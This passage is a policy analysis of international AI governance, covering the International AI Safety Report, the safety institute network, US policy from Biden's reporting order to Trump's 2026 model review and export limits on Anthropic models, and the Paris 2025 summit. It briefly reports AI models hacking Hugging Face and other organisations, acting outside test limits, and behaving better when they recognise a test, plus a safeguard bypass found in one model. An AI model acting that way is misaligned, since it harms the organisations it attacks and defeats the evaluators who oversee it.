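On biological weapons, the two editions differ largely in how much risk developers could rule out. Nobody had shown that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, and according to the International AI Safety Report, it was still hard to say how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop someone. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer because it includes real incidents. Both editions left open whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

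If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the institutes may pass a system that is unsafe in ordinary use. Seah and colleagues had seen a mild version of this problem in the network's third exercise.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly, so two shorter updates came out in late 2025. The Hugging Face incident happened five months after the second edition and makes the report's judgement on loss of control less reassuring. It does not contradict that judgement, which concerned systems that people could find no way to bring back under control.

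### Who backed each edition

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the January 2025 edition, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. Twenty-nine countries, including China, did so for the 2026 edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report.

To back the report, a government only has to nominate one expert, who can comment but cannot veto anything, and it does not have to accept the conclusions. By the standard used for the summit declarations, a nomination is weak evidence of political will. Refusing to nominate anyone may be more revealing, because the administration was apparently unwilling to be associated even with a summary of the evidence.

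China still takes part in the International AI Safety Report but has never belonged to the network of safety institutes. This may be because reviewing published research exposes no secrets, whereas testing a model can reveal the model's weaknesses and what the tester knows about weapons. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

### Why the cooperation lasted, and whether it is governance

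Technical cooperation costs governments little. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, or about $1 for every $28,600 of private investment in American AI in 2025. The British institute's budget is roughly eight times as large, which is still small for a government programme.

Security agencies also want the results, whatever their government thinks of regulation. An administration that wants to lead in AI still needs to know whether a model can break into a power grid, and how good Chinese models are. Developers benefit too, because government laboratories may have information about weapons that companies cannot easily get. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

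Members of the network have no binding obligations, so the United States could skip the third joint test without leaving. Because remaining a member takes no effort, the network's survival shows less political support than it seems to.

The main objection is that testing without the power to act is not governance. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares AI testing with car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI institutes also run tests. Britain's publishes many of its results, but the American centre has stopped doing so, and neither can set binding standards. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the British institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason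 not to push too hard for rules they oppose.

The objection is right about the present arrangement, but it is a poor reason to stop testing. A government that wanted to enforce a threshold would need people who could measure a model and get consistent results. In November 2024, three cooperating institutes could not get consistent results on school maths until they had compared their code. They have since improved, and the skill would take years to rebuild if testing stopped.

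Neither the network nor the report comes close to passing the four-part test. The network has named members, but it does not require them to do anything, and they face no consequences for staying away. In February 2025, its members stated that nobody should read their results as a judgement on whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. The report provides evidence and imposes no duties.

The network could still supply one part of a working design, the checking. A certification scheme like the one Trager and colleagues proposed would require countries to trust one another's regulators, and the institutes have begun to develop the common methods needed for that. But no member appears to have promised to accept another's results in place of its own.

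## The change in United States policy

The American retreat from the network and the safety report was part of a wider change. In October 2023 President Biden told his officials to help build an international framework for managing the risks of AI. In June 2026 the deputy secretary of state under President Trump called global AI governance a myth. While the Trump administration rejected international oversight, it tightened its own control. By that month it had testing agreements with more AI companies than Biden's administration had, and it had ordered one of them to cut off every foreign user of its best models.

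### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects ranging from discrimination to federal hiring. Its main provision for frontier AI was a reporting requirement.

The duty fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that escape human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counted. Since nobody could apply this definition with a ruler, the order set temporary figures until the Commerce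 Department wrote better ones:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

A cluster of that size has about 100,000 H100 chips. A developer with 10,000 chips would not have had to declare the cluster, but would still have had to report the run.

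Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until official guidance on testing appeared, these results had to cover any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

The reporting duty let the government see what companies were building but gave it no power to stop them. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and argued that the country needed a reliable supply of safe AI. Separately, he used emergency economic powers to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

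By the four-part test, this rule went further than anything governments signed at Bletchley. It specified who was bound and what they had to do, and a government department received the reports. But it set up no inspections to check the reports and had no penalty of its own, and it was a domestic rule that no other country had joined.

### What Biden wanted abroad

The order's international section was much softer. The secretary of state was to lead efforts to establish "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and harnessing its benefits. This mainly meant encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made, and developing common principles for regulation. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan its work on technical standards. Homeland Security was to persuade other countries to adopt safety guidelines for critical infrastructure,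 and the State Department and USAID were to write a handbook on AI for developing countries. The diplomatic and standards work excluded military and intelligence matters.

Biden also wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", which presumably meant China. But these instructions did not include negotiating a treaty, an inspectorate or a limit on training. Diplomats who carried them out in full would have secured standards, guidelines and more voluntary promises.

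### Cancelled in a day

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it called dangerous. The party said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and it instead supported AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The passage did not mention the summits or any international agreement. Other governments therefore had about six months' notice that the main American policy on frontier AI might be repealed.

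Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through an order that rescinded 78 Biden-era measures.

Ending the reporting requirement was easy because Congress had never written it into law. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require the reports, stayed in force, but his successor did not have to use it that way. Most of what the United States had contributed to international cooperation on AI safety was just as easy to reverse. The executive branch had created the safety institute, its agreements with companies were voluntary, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts did not need a Senate vote. Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's convention but did not ratify it.

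Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Trump therefore signed a replacement order on 23 January, directing three senior advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order and identify those that conflicted with the new policy.

### The new wording

The new policy was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI (*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, text carried by the Benton Institute). Trump also ordered an action plan within 180 days, and the administration published it on 23 July 2025. The plan begins by describing a race for global dominance (*America's AI Action Plan*, annotated by CNAS, 2025). Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025).

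The international part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) concentrates on exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and getting allies to adopt similar controls. It says that many international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, have proposed burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that American officials use their position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and to counter authoritarian influence. It does not recommend leaving them. Vice President Vance had already attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit that February.

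| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump administration, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | AI that is "safe and secure", with innovation and civil rights | American dominance in AI |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs | National security, above all cyberattacks |
| Allies | Partners in managing risk | Buyers of American AI and partners in its supply chain |
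| China | Not named, but presumably among the "competitors" to engage on safety | The rival in a race |
| International bodies | Places to lead "key global conversations" | Places to counter Chinese influence (2025); no basis for global governance (2026) |

Of the changes in the table, the one in risks probably matters most for frontier AI. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included models that evade human control, but the 2026 order on reviewing models provides for measuring only their capabilities in cyberattacks.

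### What stopped and what continued

The administration ended the reporting duty and opposed precautionary regulation in general, which restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In that order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". This is an exaggeration if it refers to the reporting duty, which applied only to the largest training runs and prohibited nothing. It is a little fairer to Biden's order as a whole, which gave agencies dozens of other tasks that could have led to regulation.

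The United States continued national security testing of AI, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) traces to the Biden administration. In May 2026 the renamed institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

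Export controls also continued, in a different form. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for a first tier of favoured countries, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rule also covered the weights of some models. Trump's officials decided not to enforce the rule, but they kept using export law against China and extended its use to AI models in 2026.

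### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. By its second summit, in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that thirty-five economies signed an accompanying statement on AI policy. American officials called this statement the Declaration on AI Opportunity.

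In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support regulation that promotes innovation and investment. They "plan to deepen cooperation" on energy, minerals and semiconductors, will "explore opportunities" to export AI together, and "seek to foster" a leading role for private companies. The text refers to "secure and trusted" AI but does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

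The declaration commits governments to no more than the Bletchley Declaration did, so its 35 signatures are equally weak evidence of what the signatories will do. A government could sign both without contradicting itself.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, presented the declaration as an alternative to a global framework. He argued that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also criticised "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country should build and control its own technology, arguing that it makes countries duplicate one another's investments. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", in which trusted partners specialise, trade and compete, and a country's independence comes from being able to contribute to the next breakthrough. Helberg told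 the Financial Times that no existing group was designed to manage the AI economy, and that Pax Silica would offer an alternative to UN initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact (Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026)).

Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, went further and denied that international bodies could govern AI at all. He wanted to "dispel the myth" of global AI governance developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has promoted. A year earlier, the Action Plan had directed diplomats to argue inside such bodies.

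Helberg's argument is mostly about industrial policy. It gives countries a good reason not to build their own chip factories, but hardly addresses what they should do about a model that can break into a power grid. The timing did not help his case either, because on the day he spoke, his own government was blocking most foreign access to two of America's most powerful models, a contrast The National (2026) also drew.

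### The review of models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified process for measuring the model's abilities in cyberattacks.
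3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies worried about delays and about whether they could still share models with allied countries that do their own safety tests. According to press accounts, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported the order.

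Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August and decided not to publish it. The companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, only a few employees may use the model, and secure facilities must log everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

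Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public and easy to apply but was a weak indicator of what a model could do. Trump's threshold measures a dangerous ability directly, which is better in principle, but companies cannot know in advance whether a model will cross it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that foreign developers and their governments may object to handing models to an American intelligence agency. It is also hard to see how other countries could accept the results as part of an international agreement, because they would have to trust a test they cannot see.

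The framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that these models did not yet match the best American closed models. That makes the exemption tolerable for now, but open models keep improving, and a developer cannot recall one after release.

On 10 September the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

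### How voluntary it is

Ten days after signing the order, the administration acted against Anthropic over Fable 5, a newly released model that it considered dangerous. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use, but another American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees in the United States (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, it shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the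 controls on both models.

Anthropic had shown the government the model in advance and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but this cooperation did not protect it. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House had also publicly pressed Meta to submit its models for review. Reddy observed in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models.

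The legal basis for this pressure is uncertain. The Commerce Department treated remote access to a model as an export, although its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had concluded that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. If a court ruled out such orders, the review would become much more voluntary.

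In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that the restrictions on Anthropic were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He may prove right, but three weeks later the administration chose to keep its standards secret.

### "Exactly where it is"

In September 2026 Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought that Trump and his allies were almost alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules, and that even Xi Jinping sounded more cautious. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, on social media Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that his leadership and regulatory authority were enough protection.

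The remark fits Trump's policy well if he was promising no new laws and no slowdown, but not if he was promising to leave AI companies alone. By September, "where it is" already included a secret review led by an intelligence agency and a recent order that had taken two models offline worldwide. Trump seems to want the power to intervene without rules that would bind him or anyone else in advance.

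### The administration's reasons

The case against a global framework starts with competition with China. The Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. If so, the United States has the most to lose from any limit, because it leads in both models and investment. Even supporters of a treaty accept that research on verification is at an early stage. If a president agreed to a limit now, the United States would have to rely partly on China's honesty to keep its lead.

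The second reason is economic growth. "Governments didn't build the frontier of technology here," Landau said. "Our companies did." Rules written early may also be wrong, which was Sunak's reason for not rushing to regulate in 2023.

Third, the administration distrusts bodies that its rivals could influence. Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and most have no frontier developers. Limits that fell mainly on American companies would do these states little harm, and China could win their support by offering technology or investment.

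Speed is another argument for national control. Lutnick's letter took effect within about a day, while the MIRI treaty draft would give a state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint.

### The critics' answers

A lead over China does not protect Americans from American models. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund notes that models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their tests. Since companies in both countries have had such incidents, the two governments have at least one problem in common.

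*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that restricting a model just before release does not slow development and will not fully stop similar abilities from spreading. It adds that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export order blocked that access days later. Allies also did not know whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner" under the new review.

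The argument from growth is weaker than it was in 2025, because the government now intervenes without published rules. HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to American models. Companies can usually adapt to a known threshold more easily than to a letter with a 90-minute deadline. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* points out that the secrecy may also favour companies already involved, since only they know what the framework contains.

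The objection to the UN is reasonable but applies only to some designs. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, a first group of states would write the standards, and the United States could choose its partners. The MIRI draft would give the United States a veto. Both proposals mostly address the administration's concerns about hostile majorities, but not its concerns about verification.

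### Whether the United States withdrew from a design

The United States had never accepted an international plan for controlling frontier AI, so it had none to withdraw from. In his order, Biden promised a framework but did not describe it. The Bletchley and Seoul texts set no limits, and the Council of Europe's convention does not restrict training.

The United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report and lost interest in leading the network of institutes. More importantly, it cancelled the reporting duty, its only binding rule on frontier developers. The duty could have become part of a working design for a treaty limiting training compute, though it was not one by itself. Under any such treaty, governments would need to know where the large clusters are and who is running large training jobs on them, and from 2023 American companies had to tell their government both. A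 future administration that wanted such a treaty would first have to restore the duty, preferably through a law that the next president could not cancel alone.

It is harder to judge whether political will fell. Biden was friendlier to international cooperation, but he asked American developers mainly for information. For more than two weeks, Trump's officials kept one of those developers from selling its best models to anyone abroad. They were willing to impose costs on an American company when they saw a threat to national security, but they have been much less willing to do so under rules shared with other countries. The talks with Xi are the main test of whether that could change.

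## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

France was already playing down the catastrophic risks of frontier AI by July 2024, while Biden was still president, so the change of administration in Washington does not explain how the Paris summit treated them. The summit opened on 10 February 2025, when the Trump administration was three weeks old. The statement France offered for signature left out nearly everything the Bletchley Declaration had said about these risks. Britain and the United States both declined to sign, apparently for quite different reasons.

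### When France changed the agenda

Macron decided soon after Bletchley to host the summit, and he chose Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive, to prepare it. She had co-chaired the French government's AI commission, which reported in March 2024. The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024). It suspected that talk of these risks helped justify barriers that protected the dominant companies, most of them American. To the commission, Biden's plan to make cloud companies report on their foreign customers looked like an attempt to slow down foreign developers and spy on them.

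The commission's recommendations included a World AI Organization to "evaluate and oversee AI systems", according to a summary from the French government. The proposed body might have inspected AI systems but done little else. Even so, the proposal went further than anything France later put before the summit.

In July 2024 Bouverot explained the summit's new name on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024). She thought the word "safety" drew attention to risks and kept people from being "on the front foot", while "action" promised results after two summits of talk. South Korea had already left "safety" out of the name of its summit in May. Bouverot asked what frontier models meant to citizens around the world, and preferred to talk about detecting cancer or improving education. She also ruled out further voluntary commitments, and proposed instead that companies publish how they measured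 up to technical standards. This could have become a way to check on developers, but the summit's statement set no such standard for frontier models.

Working groups had been meeting since June on five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and governance. France listed these themes in a note to other EU governments, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024).

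| Date | Choice or event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The French commission plays down frontier risks |
| June 2024 | Groups start work on the five themes |
| By 19 July 2024 | France has the new name, wants no more voluntary commitments and makes public interest AI its main goal |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US election |
| 26 November 2024 | France proposes three main results: a platform for open and inclusive AI, work on sustainability, and clearer global governance |
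| 7 February 2025 | EU governments receive a nearly final statement |
| 10 February 2025 | Macron announces €109 billion of private investment |

Trump's victory therefore cannot have caused the new name, the themes or the organisers' doubts about catastrophic risk. If anything, France was reacting against Biden. Pouget thought France designed its approach at least partly to oppose the American and British treatment of AI as a security matter.

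In July, Bouverot had wanted to "take stock" of existing commitments and look at the work of the safety institutes, but the February programme contained no follow-up from the companies that had made promises in Seoul. It is not clear when or why the organisers dropped this follow-up, so the election could have played a part.

### The investment announcements

Five days before the summit, Bouverot told French deputies that it had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025)). Macron's speech at the end of the first day was mostly a pitch to investors. The €109 billion would come from French and foreign companies and pay for data centres, among other things. Macron offered investors 35 sites, plentiful nuclear electricity and faster permits, modelled on the rebuilding of Notre-Dame (Macron's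 *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025)). He also wanted simpler European rules. The next day Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund.

The investment announcements are the part of the summit that events after Trump's election most plausibly influenced. In January, Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American AI over four years. Macron compared the French total with recent American announcements and called it "at the right scale". But the idea of courting investors was older. In July 2024, Bouverot had praised Choose France, the government's annual event for foreign investors, and said that other countries were asking for something similar at the summit.

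Current AI, a new organisation for public interest AI, started with $400 million, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. The private investment was about 280 times as much.

### The statement compared with the Bletchley text

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final text and the list of signatories.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
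|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control | No mention of any of these; the only "risks" are those to information integrity |
| Developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of unusually powerful systems | No stated responsibility |
| Testing | Part of the developers' responsibility | No mention of testing models; "audit" is one area for the public interest platform |
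| Earlier promises | None, as this was the first summit | Commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there |
| Research | Support for a network of research on frontier safety | Support for a UN scientific panel; no mention of the International AI Safety Report |
| Access and sustainability | General support for inclusion and development | Top priorities, with a public interest platform and an observatory on AI's use of energy |
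| Work | Not a main subject | A network of observatories to study the effects on jobs |

The Paris statement also contains new language on market concentration, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. It calls several times for "safe" AI but does not specify the dangers or who should prevent them.

Paris was in some respects the more practical summit. It produced a new organisation with funding, a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact, and a promise from the International Energy Agency to track how much electricity AI uses, but none of this limited frontier AI. The Paris statement does no better than the Bletchley Declaration on the four-part test, and for the same reasons. It differs in that France removed the Declaration's description of the problem.

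The draft dated 7 February in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is almost identical to the final version. The main difference is that in the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", whereas in the final version they only take note of discussions in international forums. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the working group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had spent seven months on that mapping. The summit apparently could not agree even to mention it, which suggests that it was a long way from agreeing on inspections.

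The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, 22 signed, including China. The six missing were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The other 36 signatories were Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Djibouti, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Mexico, Monaco, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Senegal, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Sweden, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Other totals are slightly higher, probably because some governments joined late. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, for example, gives 63 signatories, including 61 countries.

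### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He made four main points: American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should benefit workers (transcript in Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

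US Vice President JD Vance argued that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. Both are expensive for American companies, but neither has much to do with frontier AI, so their cost is weak evidence against requiring developers to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

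Vance's best argument was that the people most eager for regulation were often those who already led the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or the incumbents. The French commission suspected the same of American companies. The question is fair to ask of any licensing scheme, but it has less force against a rule with a high threshold. Biden's reporting duty, for example, applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it did not affect the start-ups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect.

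Vance did acknowledge one kind of danger, which depended on who had the technology. He promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", and warned countries against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states. This view supports export controls but gives little reason for shared limits, which would also bind the United States.

Vance also told the audience that AI would "never replace human beings". Christy Hoffman, head of the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, warned that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of workers within five years, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Vance's claim is harder to defend than hers because it has no time limit.

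Vance's speech was less hostile to international rules than later American statements. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. Sixteen months later, Landau called global AI governance a myth. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European precaution.

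### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Explaining Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration, a government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of it but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal well enough with "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity.

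Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. The government's complaint, however, was about omissions, which are easy to find. France had named clearer global governance as one of its three main goals, but even the reference to the governance map was later removed from the text. On security, a footnote in the draft limited the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. But the Bletchley signatories had discussed cyberattacks and biotechnology under the same limit, so France could have included them.

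There are also reasons to doubt Britain's explanation for not signing. Britain had written a vague declaration itself in 2023 and considered it worth signing. It was also trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who was about to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. That same month, Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits either explanation, because it reflected a real interest in security and also brought British vocabulary closer to Washington's. Britain's stated reasons were probably genuine, but it would have signed anyway if it had cared more about pleasing France.

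The American reasons for not signing the summit statement are less clear. The fullest account is in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended. Many attendees suspected that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. The Times had also reported that the United States insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, France met only the first condition, since the final text covers sustainability at length and endorses the UN's plans for AI. France had been playing down existential risk since the previous summer, so it may not have needed any American pressure to leave it out.

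Britain apparently wanted more in the statement, at least on security, while the United States wanted less. Counting both refusals as votes against AI safety would be a mistake, especially since the text contained so little about it. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, still thought Britain risked its credibility as a leader on safe AI. His worry was reasonable, because few people abroad would read Britain's explanation.

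### The safety report and the Seoul promises at the summit

techUK lists the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report among the summit's outcomes, but the organisers gave it little attention. Discussion of the report took place in what Ó hÉigeartaigh called a back room, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes a side event held while company executives took the main stage. Banners in the main hall meanwhile promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", as Campos and Touzet noted in their RUSI commentary. The report was the most thorough review of the science available to the delegates, so this was an odd place to put it.

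The companies' safety frameworks were also poorly handled. Participating organisations arranged presentations on them at short notice in hotels around Paris. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for publishing new commitments before the summit and asked where Mistral's were. The French government was better placed than any other to put that question to Mistral, France's leading developer. The statement does not name the companies that had missed the deadline.

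Ministers at Seoul had also promised to develop proposals on risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention this promise. A summit deadline matters only if someone follows up on it, and France, as host, did not want to.

### Reactions and the French reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to be better than people at almost all cognitive tasks, possibly by 2026 and almost certainly by 2030. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called the summit a "belly-flop" and felt the organisers were almost trying to undo Bletchley.

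Bengio was more sympathetic to the hosts, and before the summit he praised their concern for poorer countries. But he argued that nobody could still dismiss loss of control as science fiction, and that the possible harm was severe enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed on how likely it was.

Civil society groups had other complaints. The EFF, an American digital rights organisation, thought the summit's shortcomings were obvious before it began. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the German group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp asked whether the summit was a missed opportunity. But they were pleased that AI's environmental impact had become an issue in international politics, and they expected it to remain one. Axios reported that Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, was confident that important discussions about safety and responsibility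 would continue.

Others welcomed the end of the Bletchley agenda. MacCarthy (2025) titled his piece *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. A commentary on the trade and development site eTrade for all called the summit a success that clarified the debate, even without the American and British signatures. Some researchers had complained since 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from other harms. Margaret Mitchell, the chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, added that much of this talk gave policymakers nothing specific to do.

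Mitchell makes a good point about the Bletchley Declaration, which gave governments no specific task. But the Seoul promises gave companies specific tasks, and the Paris summit neglected those promises as well. The wider agenda didn't emphasize present harms either, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of them was also "notably muted". In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Stanford political scientist Rob Reich saw a shift from risk and safety to "AI opportunity" and national self-interest.

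Bouverot replied that France was broadening the conversation and that public debate had already moved on from the "science fiction moment" of 2023. She said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control "today", and that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. She criticised "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks, according to *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025). She was more careful in *Bending AI development towards shared progress* (Bouverot, 2025), an article that appeared just after the summit and included loss of control among the concerns about AI.

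She was right about the systems of early 2025, and the International AI Safety Report reached the same conclusion. But the report also found that experts disagreed about the years ahead, and a summit based on the scientific consensus would have presented that disagreement to the leaders.

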